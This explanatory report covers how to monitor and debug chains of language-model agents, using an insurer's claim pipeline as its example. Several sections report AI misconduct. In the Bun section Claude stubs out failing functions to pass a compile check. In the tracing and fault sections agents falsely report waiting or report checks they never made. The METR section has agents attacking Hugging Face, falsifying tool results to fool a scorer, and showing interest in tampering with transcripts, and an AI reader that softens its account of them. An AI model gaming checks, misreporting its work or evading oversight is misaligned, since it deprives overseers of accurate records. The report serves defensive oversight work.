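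Similarity also affects language models that act as judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared judges' ratings of dozens of models and reports that judges favour models similar to themselves. A judge similar to the assessor may therefore approve a bad decision because it would have made the same one. Choosing a judge from another developer reduces this bias, but the agreement between accurate models suggests that some of it will remain.

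Giving the judge different evidence can help more than changing its developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of the assessor's decisions are wrong because the record is wrong, and another 1% because of faulty reasoning. An excellent judge from another developer that reads only the record might catch 90% of the reasoning mistakes, leaving 4.1% of decisions wrong. A mediocre judge that also has the claim form and catches 60% of both kinds of mistake would leave 2% wrong. Likewise, in Singh and Pawar's detection test, the program with reference figures found more errors than the judge without them.

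### Porting Bun to Rust

Tests can replace much of the reading when someone wrote them before the AI started work. Anthropic bought Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had Claude translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days and added more than a million lines. Sumner watched the work closely and read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on tests and on reviews by other copies of Claude.

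Two reviewers examined each change without seeing the writer's reasoning, and both were told to look for faults. They caught serious bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Hiding the writer's reasoning stops a reviewer from simply accepting the writer's justification, but it doesn't remove the blind spots that two copies of one model share.

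Checking only that the code compiled was easy to get around. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with stubs, which do none of the original work. Sumner had the reviewers reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped after he changed the instructions.

The tests were much harder to pass. Bun's test suite is written in a third language, TypeScript, so the team could run it unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system it made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

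The rewrite still broke at least 19 things, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line that tracked changed files ended up inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers but failed for users. In another, Claude left a temporary number in the code, which lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

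The suite could show only that the new program gave the expected results in the cases people had written down, not that the old program was right. The new version fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the previous one, even though the team had used the same suite on that version. One test failed because the program had improved. The test required an error from a file nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory and could read the file.

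The team now also runs a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs, to test cases nobody thought to write down. It has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. Sumner reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June and that barely anyone noticed. He works for the company that sells the model, so independent evidence is useful. Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic shipped it but doesn't show how reliable it is.

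### 722 manuscripts and their proofs

Mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof by writing it in Lean, a programming language designed for this. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

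According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all of the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so the production process wasn't a long chain. But some manuscripts built on others, and an error could pass between them as it does between agents. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

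Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument, so a complete set of Lean proofs would probably have caught the error before publication.

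Without a Lean proof, someone has to read the argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, considered seven of them relevant and found only one that Lean had verified. The sample is small and covers only one field, but it suggests that some fields may differ greatly from the overall figure of 42%.

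A reader of a Lean proof has to check the theorem and its definitions rather than the proof itself. This is usually much less work, but it takes someone who knows the field. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), on an earlier OpenAI release, points out that Lean proves the statement as written. Someone still has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture that mathematicians meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, so a formula with the wrong type of number can be provable but mean something else. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI staff helped to write the Lean proofs for the ten results in that earlier release and took responsibility for their correctness.

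Lean also can't show that a result is new or important, or help a reader understand it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript on a favourite problem. With a Lean proof, that colleague could have been sure the theorem was true, but the argument would have been no clearer.

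## Recording a run and finding the step that failed

When a gate stops the letter refusing the burst-pipe claim, or the owner complains after receiving it, someone at the insurer has to find out which step went wrong. The letter doesn't show this, and the agents' later explanations may be inaccurate, so the staff need the trace, if the harness kept one.

### What a trace needs to contain

| What the harness stores | What it could settle about the claim |
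|---|---|
| Full input of every call | Whether the assessor could see the date on the invoice |
| Full output of every call | Whether the document reader wrote 4 March or a later step changed the date |
| Model version and settings | Whether a fallback model read the form |
| Parent call | Which agent or program started this call |
| Tool results | Which start date the policy database returned |
| Source of each stored fact | Which box on which page the date came from |
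| Effects on outside systems | Whether the letter or a payment has already gone out |
| Errors, retries and anything the harness wrote itself | Whether an agent made the decision at all |

The full input is the text that the model received. If the harness saves only its template and the customer's data, nobody can tell later whether it cut an old message or added a summary.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend storing each fact with its source (its provenance), the time it was observed, its uncertainty and the conclusions that depend on it. An insurer that corrects the date can then find the decision and the letter that relied on it.

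Records of a run's effects on outside systems are easy to overlook because nothing inside the chain depends on them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would clear its false belief, but the account would keep the wrong name until someone noticed.

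A trace should also be append-only, so that software can add entries but can't change old ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes such a log for an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. When the agent revises its judgement about a fault, the earlier judgement stays in the log.

### A common format

Tracing is older than language models. Large websites split each request among many programs, and in 2010 engineers at Google described Dapper, a tool that linked the records of each program's work on a request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring products support, provides a common format for traces. It records each operation as a span with a start time, an end time, an identifier and the identifier of its parent span. The parent links let a program draw the whole run as a tree.

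OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the requested model, the model that answered, the sampling settings, the token counts and the tool calls. Monitoring software from different suppliers can then read the same trace. In 2025 the project still classed these conventions as under development, so the names could change.

A trace can follow the format and still lack what the insurer needs to investigate the claim. The conventions make recording the text of prompts and answers optional because it may contain personal data, so an insurer that only turns tracing on may learn how long the assessor took but not what it read. The tree can also be misleading because, in a fixed sequence, the harness starts all four agents, so all four spans have the same parent. Nothing in that tree shows that the assessor's input came from the document reader's output,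 so the insurer has to record that connection separately.

### Why running a claim again is not a replay

Because models sample their outputs at random, a chain that failed once may not fail again on the same input. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that messages between agents also have no fixed type, so a rerun can change both the content and format of the message the next agent reads.

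Jha and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving agents the same diagnostic problems several times. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 89% of the problems at least once, 74% in most runs and only 51% in every run. (The paper's introduction gives the best agent of this type a recall of just 13.81% on single runs, presumably on a stricter measure, so the spread between runs is more informative than the level.)

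Outside systems change too, so by the time anyone investigates, the insurer may have updated the policy database and the provider may have withdrawn the model. A rerun can also repeat an action. Ordinary payment software attaches a key to each request so that the bank can ignore duplicates. But as Wang and colleagues explain, an agent writes its request afresh each time, so a key computed from the first version may not match the second. They cite LIMBO, a benchmark in which leading models duplicated a write that was still in progress, or that the system delivered again, in 56% to 74% of episodes. Putting a key on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

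As a weaker alternative to a replay, the insurer can rerun the assessor with a different date, as in the test for reliance, but many times and with stored tool results instead of live systems. If the assessor refuses the claim in all 20 runs with the stored record, and pays it in 19 of 20 when only the date is changed, the date is very probably the cause. This works only while the assessor requests the same information as before, because the trace has no stored result for a new request.

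### Fourteen kinds of failure

An insurer with hundreds of failed traces will want to sort them by type of failure. Most recent work uses or extends the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three groups. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied MAST to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
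| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

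Studies of this kind usually report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Cemri and colleagues report a κ of 0.88 between human annotators, but they measured it on only 15 traces. A language model produced most of the labels, and its agreement with people was 0.77. The categories themselves came from an analysis of 150 traces, according to the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*.

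Agreement may be lower on messier material. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), two people independently labelled 150 failures from GitHub. Their agreement (κ) ranged from 0.65 for the type of failure to 0.71 for its source. A person and a language model agreed more closely on the names of the failures, at 0.81, so high agreement with a model doesn't mean a second person would choose the same label.

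*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also notes that MAST was derived from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets, as MAST defines them, require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent keeps its own context, as the insurer's agents do. Cemri and colleagues measured failure rates of 41% to 87% in open-source frameworks on test tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite these as rates "in production", but they are little help in estimating an insurer's failure rate.

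The larger problem in repairing a chain is that a failure mode describes a symptom rather than the original fault. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 runs with MAST's failure mode "incorrect verification" and then looked for the original fault in each. They found 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs, four misread observations and two defective task descriptions. Telling the verifier to be more careful would be a poor repair for most of these. To catch a fabrication, the verifier needs the source of the claimed fact, and after a corrupted handoff it needs the user's original request.

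### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent and which step caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When corpus to test whether language models can do this. The corpus has 184 failed runs from 127 systems that were answering research questions. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, each for a different question, and each supplied one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs four agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code.

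They call an agent's mistake at a given step a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, while keeping the earlier steps and adjusting the later ones, would turn the failed run into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the target is the earliest one, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

The definition of a decisive error depends on what happens to the steps after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that these steps are adjusted to ensure correctness. If that means correcting every later mistake, then fixing the first mistake in any solvable run would lead to success, and the decisive error would always be the first mistake, even a trivial one. If the agents carry on by themselves after the correction, they may succeed in some reruns and fail in others, so one rerun can't show whether the mistake was decisive. In practice, three experts read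 the logs and judged what a correction would have done, without rerunning anything.

This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failed run, and each of them was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. At that pace, an insurer with ten failed claims a day would need one person to spend more than half of each working day just locating the mistakes.

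Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a log. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On the long Magentic-One runs, the best method named the correct step in 8.77% of cases, or about five runs. These results are from 2025, and the models are now well out of date.

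Newer benchmarks have also changed what annotators see. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people experienced in debugging such systems read complete traces, including tool interactions, and kept a label only when all three agreed. Unanimous labels make scoring easier, but they don't show how often the annotators first disagreed.

### The first mistake in a long run

Stronger models still find this hard in 2026. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,518 runs, of up to 200 steps each, by agents doing software engineering, operating computers and analysing biological data. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. By that standard, an assessor that refuses a claim because of a wrong date in the record makes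 no mistake. Agreement between two annotators was κ = 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and κ = 0.73 on where the mistake was.

Rahman and colleagues then gave failed runs to six leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best accuracy in identifying the exact step was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. The runs averaged about 30 steps, so random guessing would succeed roughly 3% of the time. The models are clearly using the trace, but anyone who acted on their answers would usually repair the wrong step. These figures can't be compared with the 14.2% from Who&When to measure progress, because the runs and the definition of the step both differ.

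The traces suggest why the failed step is hard to find. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct by itself. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, these rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the increase may come from hard tasks, which produce wrong steps close together whether or not one causes the next.

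In about 43% of the failed runs, the work deteriorated gradually, so no single step can be identified as the cause.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small specialised model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with every step marked right or wrong. They report that it located first mistakes more accurately than the leading large models, including in scientific runs, which were not in its training data. They also had Scout choose among several attempts at the same task. With five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. On software tasks, it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. Choosing a good attempt is easier than finding the step that ruined a bad one, so these gains don't show how well Scout would find errors in failed runs. The obstacle for an insurer is the training data, because someone would first have to mark the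 steps of many old claims.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from traces that Cemri and colleagues had released. They wanted more detail than the earlier corpora provided about where each fault entered, how it spread, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, and what might have stopped it. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole trace and filled in a form with 38 fields, citing the step or line for every event.

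Forty-two percent of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact it hadn't looked up, reported a check it hadn't made, or gave a tool a made-up value, such as a placeholder for a password. Misread or dropped observations accounted for 11%.

In the Who&When runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the failing output was 67% of the run. Similarly, most of the final errors in Barrak's three-step chains were already in the planner's answer.

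In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agents did not act on it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

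An agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was wrong in 29 runs, or 31%. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption behind it. For example, an orchestrator looking for a document on the wrong website can detect that it is repeating itself, choose different search terms, and continue on the same website.

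These last findings look worse than they are because every run in the sample failed. If an agent had used the evidence and fully repaired the error, the run would probably have succeeded, and Wang and colleagues would not have included it. Their figures therefore describe failed runs and can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore evidence in general. Rahman and colleagues also included successful runs, and the agents in their sample recovered from almost a third of first mistakes.

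Jha and colleagues also found a different pattern in IT diagnosis, where agents seldom ignored evidence they had and failed more often because they never fetched the evidence they needed. The tasks differ, and newer models may also be better at using the evidence they have, since most of the Who&When agents ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both problems would occur in the insurance chain. The assessor can't fetch the claim form, and it might still overlook an invoice date that is in the record.

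Wang and colleagues then judged which controls would have seen each error and been able to reach it.

| Control | Runs it would have reached, of 95 | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Written task requirements, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 41 | 17 |
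| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Requiring a source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs, provided the fault had been detected. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan again.

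These are judgements about traces, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The figure for independent judges is probably too high. A judge that reads the evidence could have noticed the error, but the best judges in Rahman and colleagues' test found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. The case for requiring sources is more convincing, because the harness can reject an unsourced claim without interpreting it. It would still accept a false claim with a real source, like the misread date.

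The study has other limits. A language model did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with people. They expect a human check would change some of the fault-type labels. They annotated only about half of their prepared traces, chosen by batch, and left out the longest. In 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides no evidence about payments that have already gone out.

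### When the harness wrote the answer

The model provider's content filter ended 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) by rejecting a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The algorithm-designed systems had no such crashes. These counts come from a text search of all 184 Who&When runs, so they don't depend on the annotator.

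The experts who labelled the corpus blamed the orchestrator in four of the 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web browser, in the other 21. Some of those labels may still identify real mistakes, because the team could already have gone wrong when the filter stopped it, but nobody can know whether it would have recovered. These runs make up about 14% of the corpus, and an attribution method scores well on them by matching labels that leave out the crash.

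The same thing could happen at the insurer. If a claim describes an assault and the provider's filter blocks the assessor's request, a badly written harness might fill the empty decision field with "decline". The letter writer would then write a fluent explanation for a decision no agent had made. The harness should return "no decision" and stop processing the claim. The trace should record whether a model or the harness wrote each output.

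### Where to put the blame for one refusal

Suppose someone copied the document reader's instructions from an American office, so the reader is set to treat the first number in a date as the month. It follows the instructions and records 4 March. This time the record also includes the date of the plumber's visit, 3 April. The assessor remarks that a month's delay is unusual but still refuses the claim.

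| Question | Answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the fault enter? | In the instructions, before any agent had acted | Rewrite the instructions |
| What is the earliest agent action whose correction would have led to payment? | The document reader's record | Correct the date and run this claim again |
| Which agent had the evidence to stop the error? | The assessor | Hold any claim with conflicting dates |

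Wang and colleagues' method would trace the failure to the instructions, because it looks for the earliest fault that leads to the failure. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the document reader would be at fault, because only agents can make mistakes in their model. A manager who asks which agent is most to blame may well be told it was the assessor. The insurer should fix all three, but would probably fix only one if the report named a single cause.

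Such differences are common in the real corpus. In 40 of 88 runs, the origin that Wang and colleagues identified was the step the experts had called decisive. In 37 it was earlier, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption and the step the experts chose only acted on it. In the other 11 it was later, mostly because the experts had marked a real mistake that the agents went on to repair, while a different fault caused the failure.

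*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and the surrounding software before blaming any agent. An investigator can do this by changing one component at a time and seeing whether the failure remains. If a second model also refuses the burst-pipe claim when given the same record, the insurer should check the record before replacing the assessor. The guide also recommends recording a model's proposed explanation in the trace separately from the one a person has signed, and it allows a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes.

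### Estimating risk from a trace

These methods start from a run known to have failed. Most of the insurer's runs will look fine, and it needs a way to pick out the ones that probably failed. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) developed Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), which estimates from a trace how likely each agent is to be wrong.

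An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, treats an upstream error as contamination, so a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's estimated risk. IE-Prop learns two effects for each exchange, δ₀ if the sender was right and δ₁ if it was wrong. Either can raise or lower the receiver's risk. For example, δ₁ could be negative if the assessor rejected a bad record and asked for the form.

The method works in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turn a probability into a number that other effects can add to. Let b be the receiver's log-odds of error from its own signs of uncertainty, and r the sender's estimated risk. With one sender, the receiver's risk is

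σ(b + (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The software applies this to each agent in order, so the document reader's risk affects the assessor's, and the assessor's affects the letter writer's.

In an invented example, the assessor appears fairly confident and b is −2, a risk of 12%. The document reader's risk is 30%, and δ₀ is −0.5 and δ₁ is 3 because the assessor relied heavily on the record. The formula gives a total of −1.45, a risk of 19%. This is an approximation, because the formula averages the two effects before converting them to a probability. Calculating the risk for a right record and for a wrong one, and then averaging those, gives 27%. Ganguly and colleagues chose the approximation because the exact calculation doubles in length with every extra sender. In a fixed sequence each agent has only one sender, so the exact calculation stays short.

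The tests of IE-Prop used teams of four agents, arranged as a sequence, a fully connected group or a hierarchy. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. IE-Prop raised AUROC for the last agent by about 0.05 on average over the baseline. In the sequences, tracking risk over several steps rather than just the last exchange accounted for about 0.03 of the gain.

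These gains are small, and the results vary a lot. For sequences of the smallest model on medical questions, IE-Prop scored between 0.52 and 0.53. With the largest model in a sequence, PropUQ-MAS did better in four of six comparisons on arithmetic and medical questions. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the models an insurer would use.

IE-Prop can score an exchange only after the receiver has written its output, so it can't stop the assessor from reading a bad record. The insurer could still run it before the letter goes out and send the riskiest claims to a clerk. The insurer would first need past claims on which someone had marked every agent's output right or wrong. If that person judged the document reader's work without opening the form, the method would learn to treat misread dates as safe.

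## Reading what the agents say to each other

A clerk who receives one of the insurer's riskiest claims can read the whole trace. A complete trace shows what each agent received and what it passed on, so for the burst-pipe claim she could find the step at which 3 April became 4 March. To learn what an agent left out, she has to compare what it received with what it passed on. She still can't be sure that an agent's stated reasons produced its decision, and she can read only a few traces a day.

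### Seventy thousand messages

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to read a much larger set of messages. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks and had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why.

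They had about 63,000 messages, 6,000 files and 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. At ten seconds each, one person could read the messages in about 175 hours, but few of them make sense without the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

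The investigators also had to find out what was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Two of those six came from an agent whose transcript was missing a stretch of activity. That agent later came across the messages and didn't remember sending them.

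From this, METR concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. If agents in the dataset had written exactly 95% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include 99 or more of their messages less than 4% of the time. The sample therefore supports a figure above 95%, but is too small to show that the figure is well above 95%.

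On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators couldn't have learned what the other transcripts contained by reading these more carefully. An insurer can check for similar gaps in its records by picking 100 letters at random and looking for the trace behind each one.

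### AI agents as readers

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents, often with their own subagents, followed up the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators read the excerpts these agents picked out and some random ones. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI.

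The AI readers made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on the wording of the search. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches gave about 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering.

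Human reading time also remained a constraint. The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to work through much of the analysis for three of the twelve searches.

Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

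GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. The investigators are less certain of their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but they couldn't have covered this much material in the time they had without AI.

A forum commenter on the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* worries about the same bias in routine monitoring. An employee who handles alerts from hundreds of agents will read summaries of summaries, and a model biased in the agents' favor could soften the account at each level. An insurer can reduce this risk by having its AI reader quote the passage behind every finding, so the clerk can judge the agent's own words.

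### What a message leaves out

Summaries that agents write for one another can also leave out what the receiver needs. In an example from *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), one model sends another a message that refers to a marker in a document to show where to insert some text. The message doesn't include the fact that the marker separates paragraphs, so the second model puts the text in the wrong place.

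Results in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) suggest how much short handoffs can lower accuracy. In one version of the paper's four-agent chain, each agent passed on only the last 128 tokens of its text. This version scored 85.5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 92.3% for a chain that passed on full text, and 65.9% on medical examination questions, compared with 75.0%. The agents with short handoffs also did their intermediate reasoning without writing it out, which may explain some of the difference.

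A shortened message can look complete to someone reading the trace, so the harness could list every date, sum and name that appears in an agent's input but not in its output. Many of these omissions will be harmless, but the clerk would notice if the date of the plumber's visit had disappeared.

### Checks that never happened

An assessor might write "I confirmed the date against the invoice" without having opened the invoice. Language models learn from text in which such a sentence usually follows the work, but they can produce it without doing the work. Fabrications, including false reports of checks, were the second most common kind of fault in Wang and colleagues' failed runs. The next agent normally receives only the claim that a check took place, so it can't tell whether the claim is true.

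The harness can compare each check an agent reports with the tool calls recorded in the trace and reject the message if no call matches.

This works only if the agents can't alter the record. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results. They were experimenting with ways to fool the automated scorer they believed would read the transcripts. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the result "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but they can't rule out subtler ones. An insurer's agents are much more likely to invent a check than to tamper with a log, but the insurer should still store the log where no agent can write to it.

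### Reasons that did not drive the decision

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Training mostly rewards them for the answer, so the reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models (system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

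Suppose the insurer's file notes that the owner has complained twice before. The assessor could refuse a borderline claim and cite a policy clause, even though it would have paid without the note. The clerk would find nothing wrong with the stated reason. Only rerunning the claim with and without the note would show whether it affected the decision.

### Shorthand

Agents that write to one another repeatedly can develop conventions that people find hard to follow. On the message board in the OpenAI incident, agents started messages with "zz" because their usual reading tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages at the top of the list. A typical request put the addressee, the sender, the state of the task and the question into a single string of capitals and underscores. The agents used "poisoned" to describe an agent that had already seen the answer to its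 task by illegitimate means.

The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it referred to an agent, usually the one that coordinated much of the work. They also had trouble writing rules to sort the messages automatically. About 82,000 of the 1.2 million entries on the board, or 7%, fitted none of their categories. Most of these looked like fragments of files, but some were messages. The investigators also couldn't find a reliable rule for identifying messages addressed to a particular agent.

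Shorthand has less opportunity to develop in the insurer's chain, because each agent writes once and never gets a reply. The harness can also require fixed fields with defined meanings. Agents that discuss a claim freely over many rounds would need closer attention.

### Handing over internal state instead of text

Some researchers have removed text from the handoff altogether. In latent communication, one model passes its internal numerical state to another.

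A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the smallest Qwen3 model. It passes this list through many layers, which adjust it based on the earlier tokens. Each layer also computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how much later tokens draw on this one, and the value is the information they take from it. The software stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

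For each token in a message, the model converts its final list of numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The message contains only the tokens picked, not their probabilities. If the document reader gave almost equal probability to 3 April and 4 March, the record would show one date with no sign of uncertainty, though the model's internal state might still contain traces of the other date.

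The system that Zou and colleagues built, LatentMAS, has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all copies of the same model. The planner reads the question, but the software doesn't pick a token. It takes the final list of numbers, h, and feeds it back in as the next input. Final lists have a different statistical pattern from the lists the model normally receives, so the software first multiplies h by a fixed matrix:

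e = hWₐ, where Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺W_in

Here W_in is the table that turns tokens into input lists, W_out is the table that turns final lists into token scores, and W_out⁺ is a pseudo-inverse that approximately reverses W_out. The software repeats this for up to 80 steps, then places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's. The critic and refiner work the same way, and only the solver writes text.

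LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the same chain using text, and used 71% fewer output tokens. The gains in accuracy are less certain. The paper reports that accuracy improved over text by an average of 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for a version with parallel experts and a summarizer. But its detailed results for the Qwen models show average gains of only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively.

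The improvement may not come from the cache handoff. Agents that reasoned in text but passed on their caches scored lower on all three benchmarks tested than agents that both reasoned and communicated in text. On the medical questions, for example, they scored 71.2%, compared with 75.0% for the text-only agents.

### Connecting two different models

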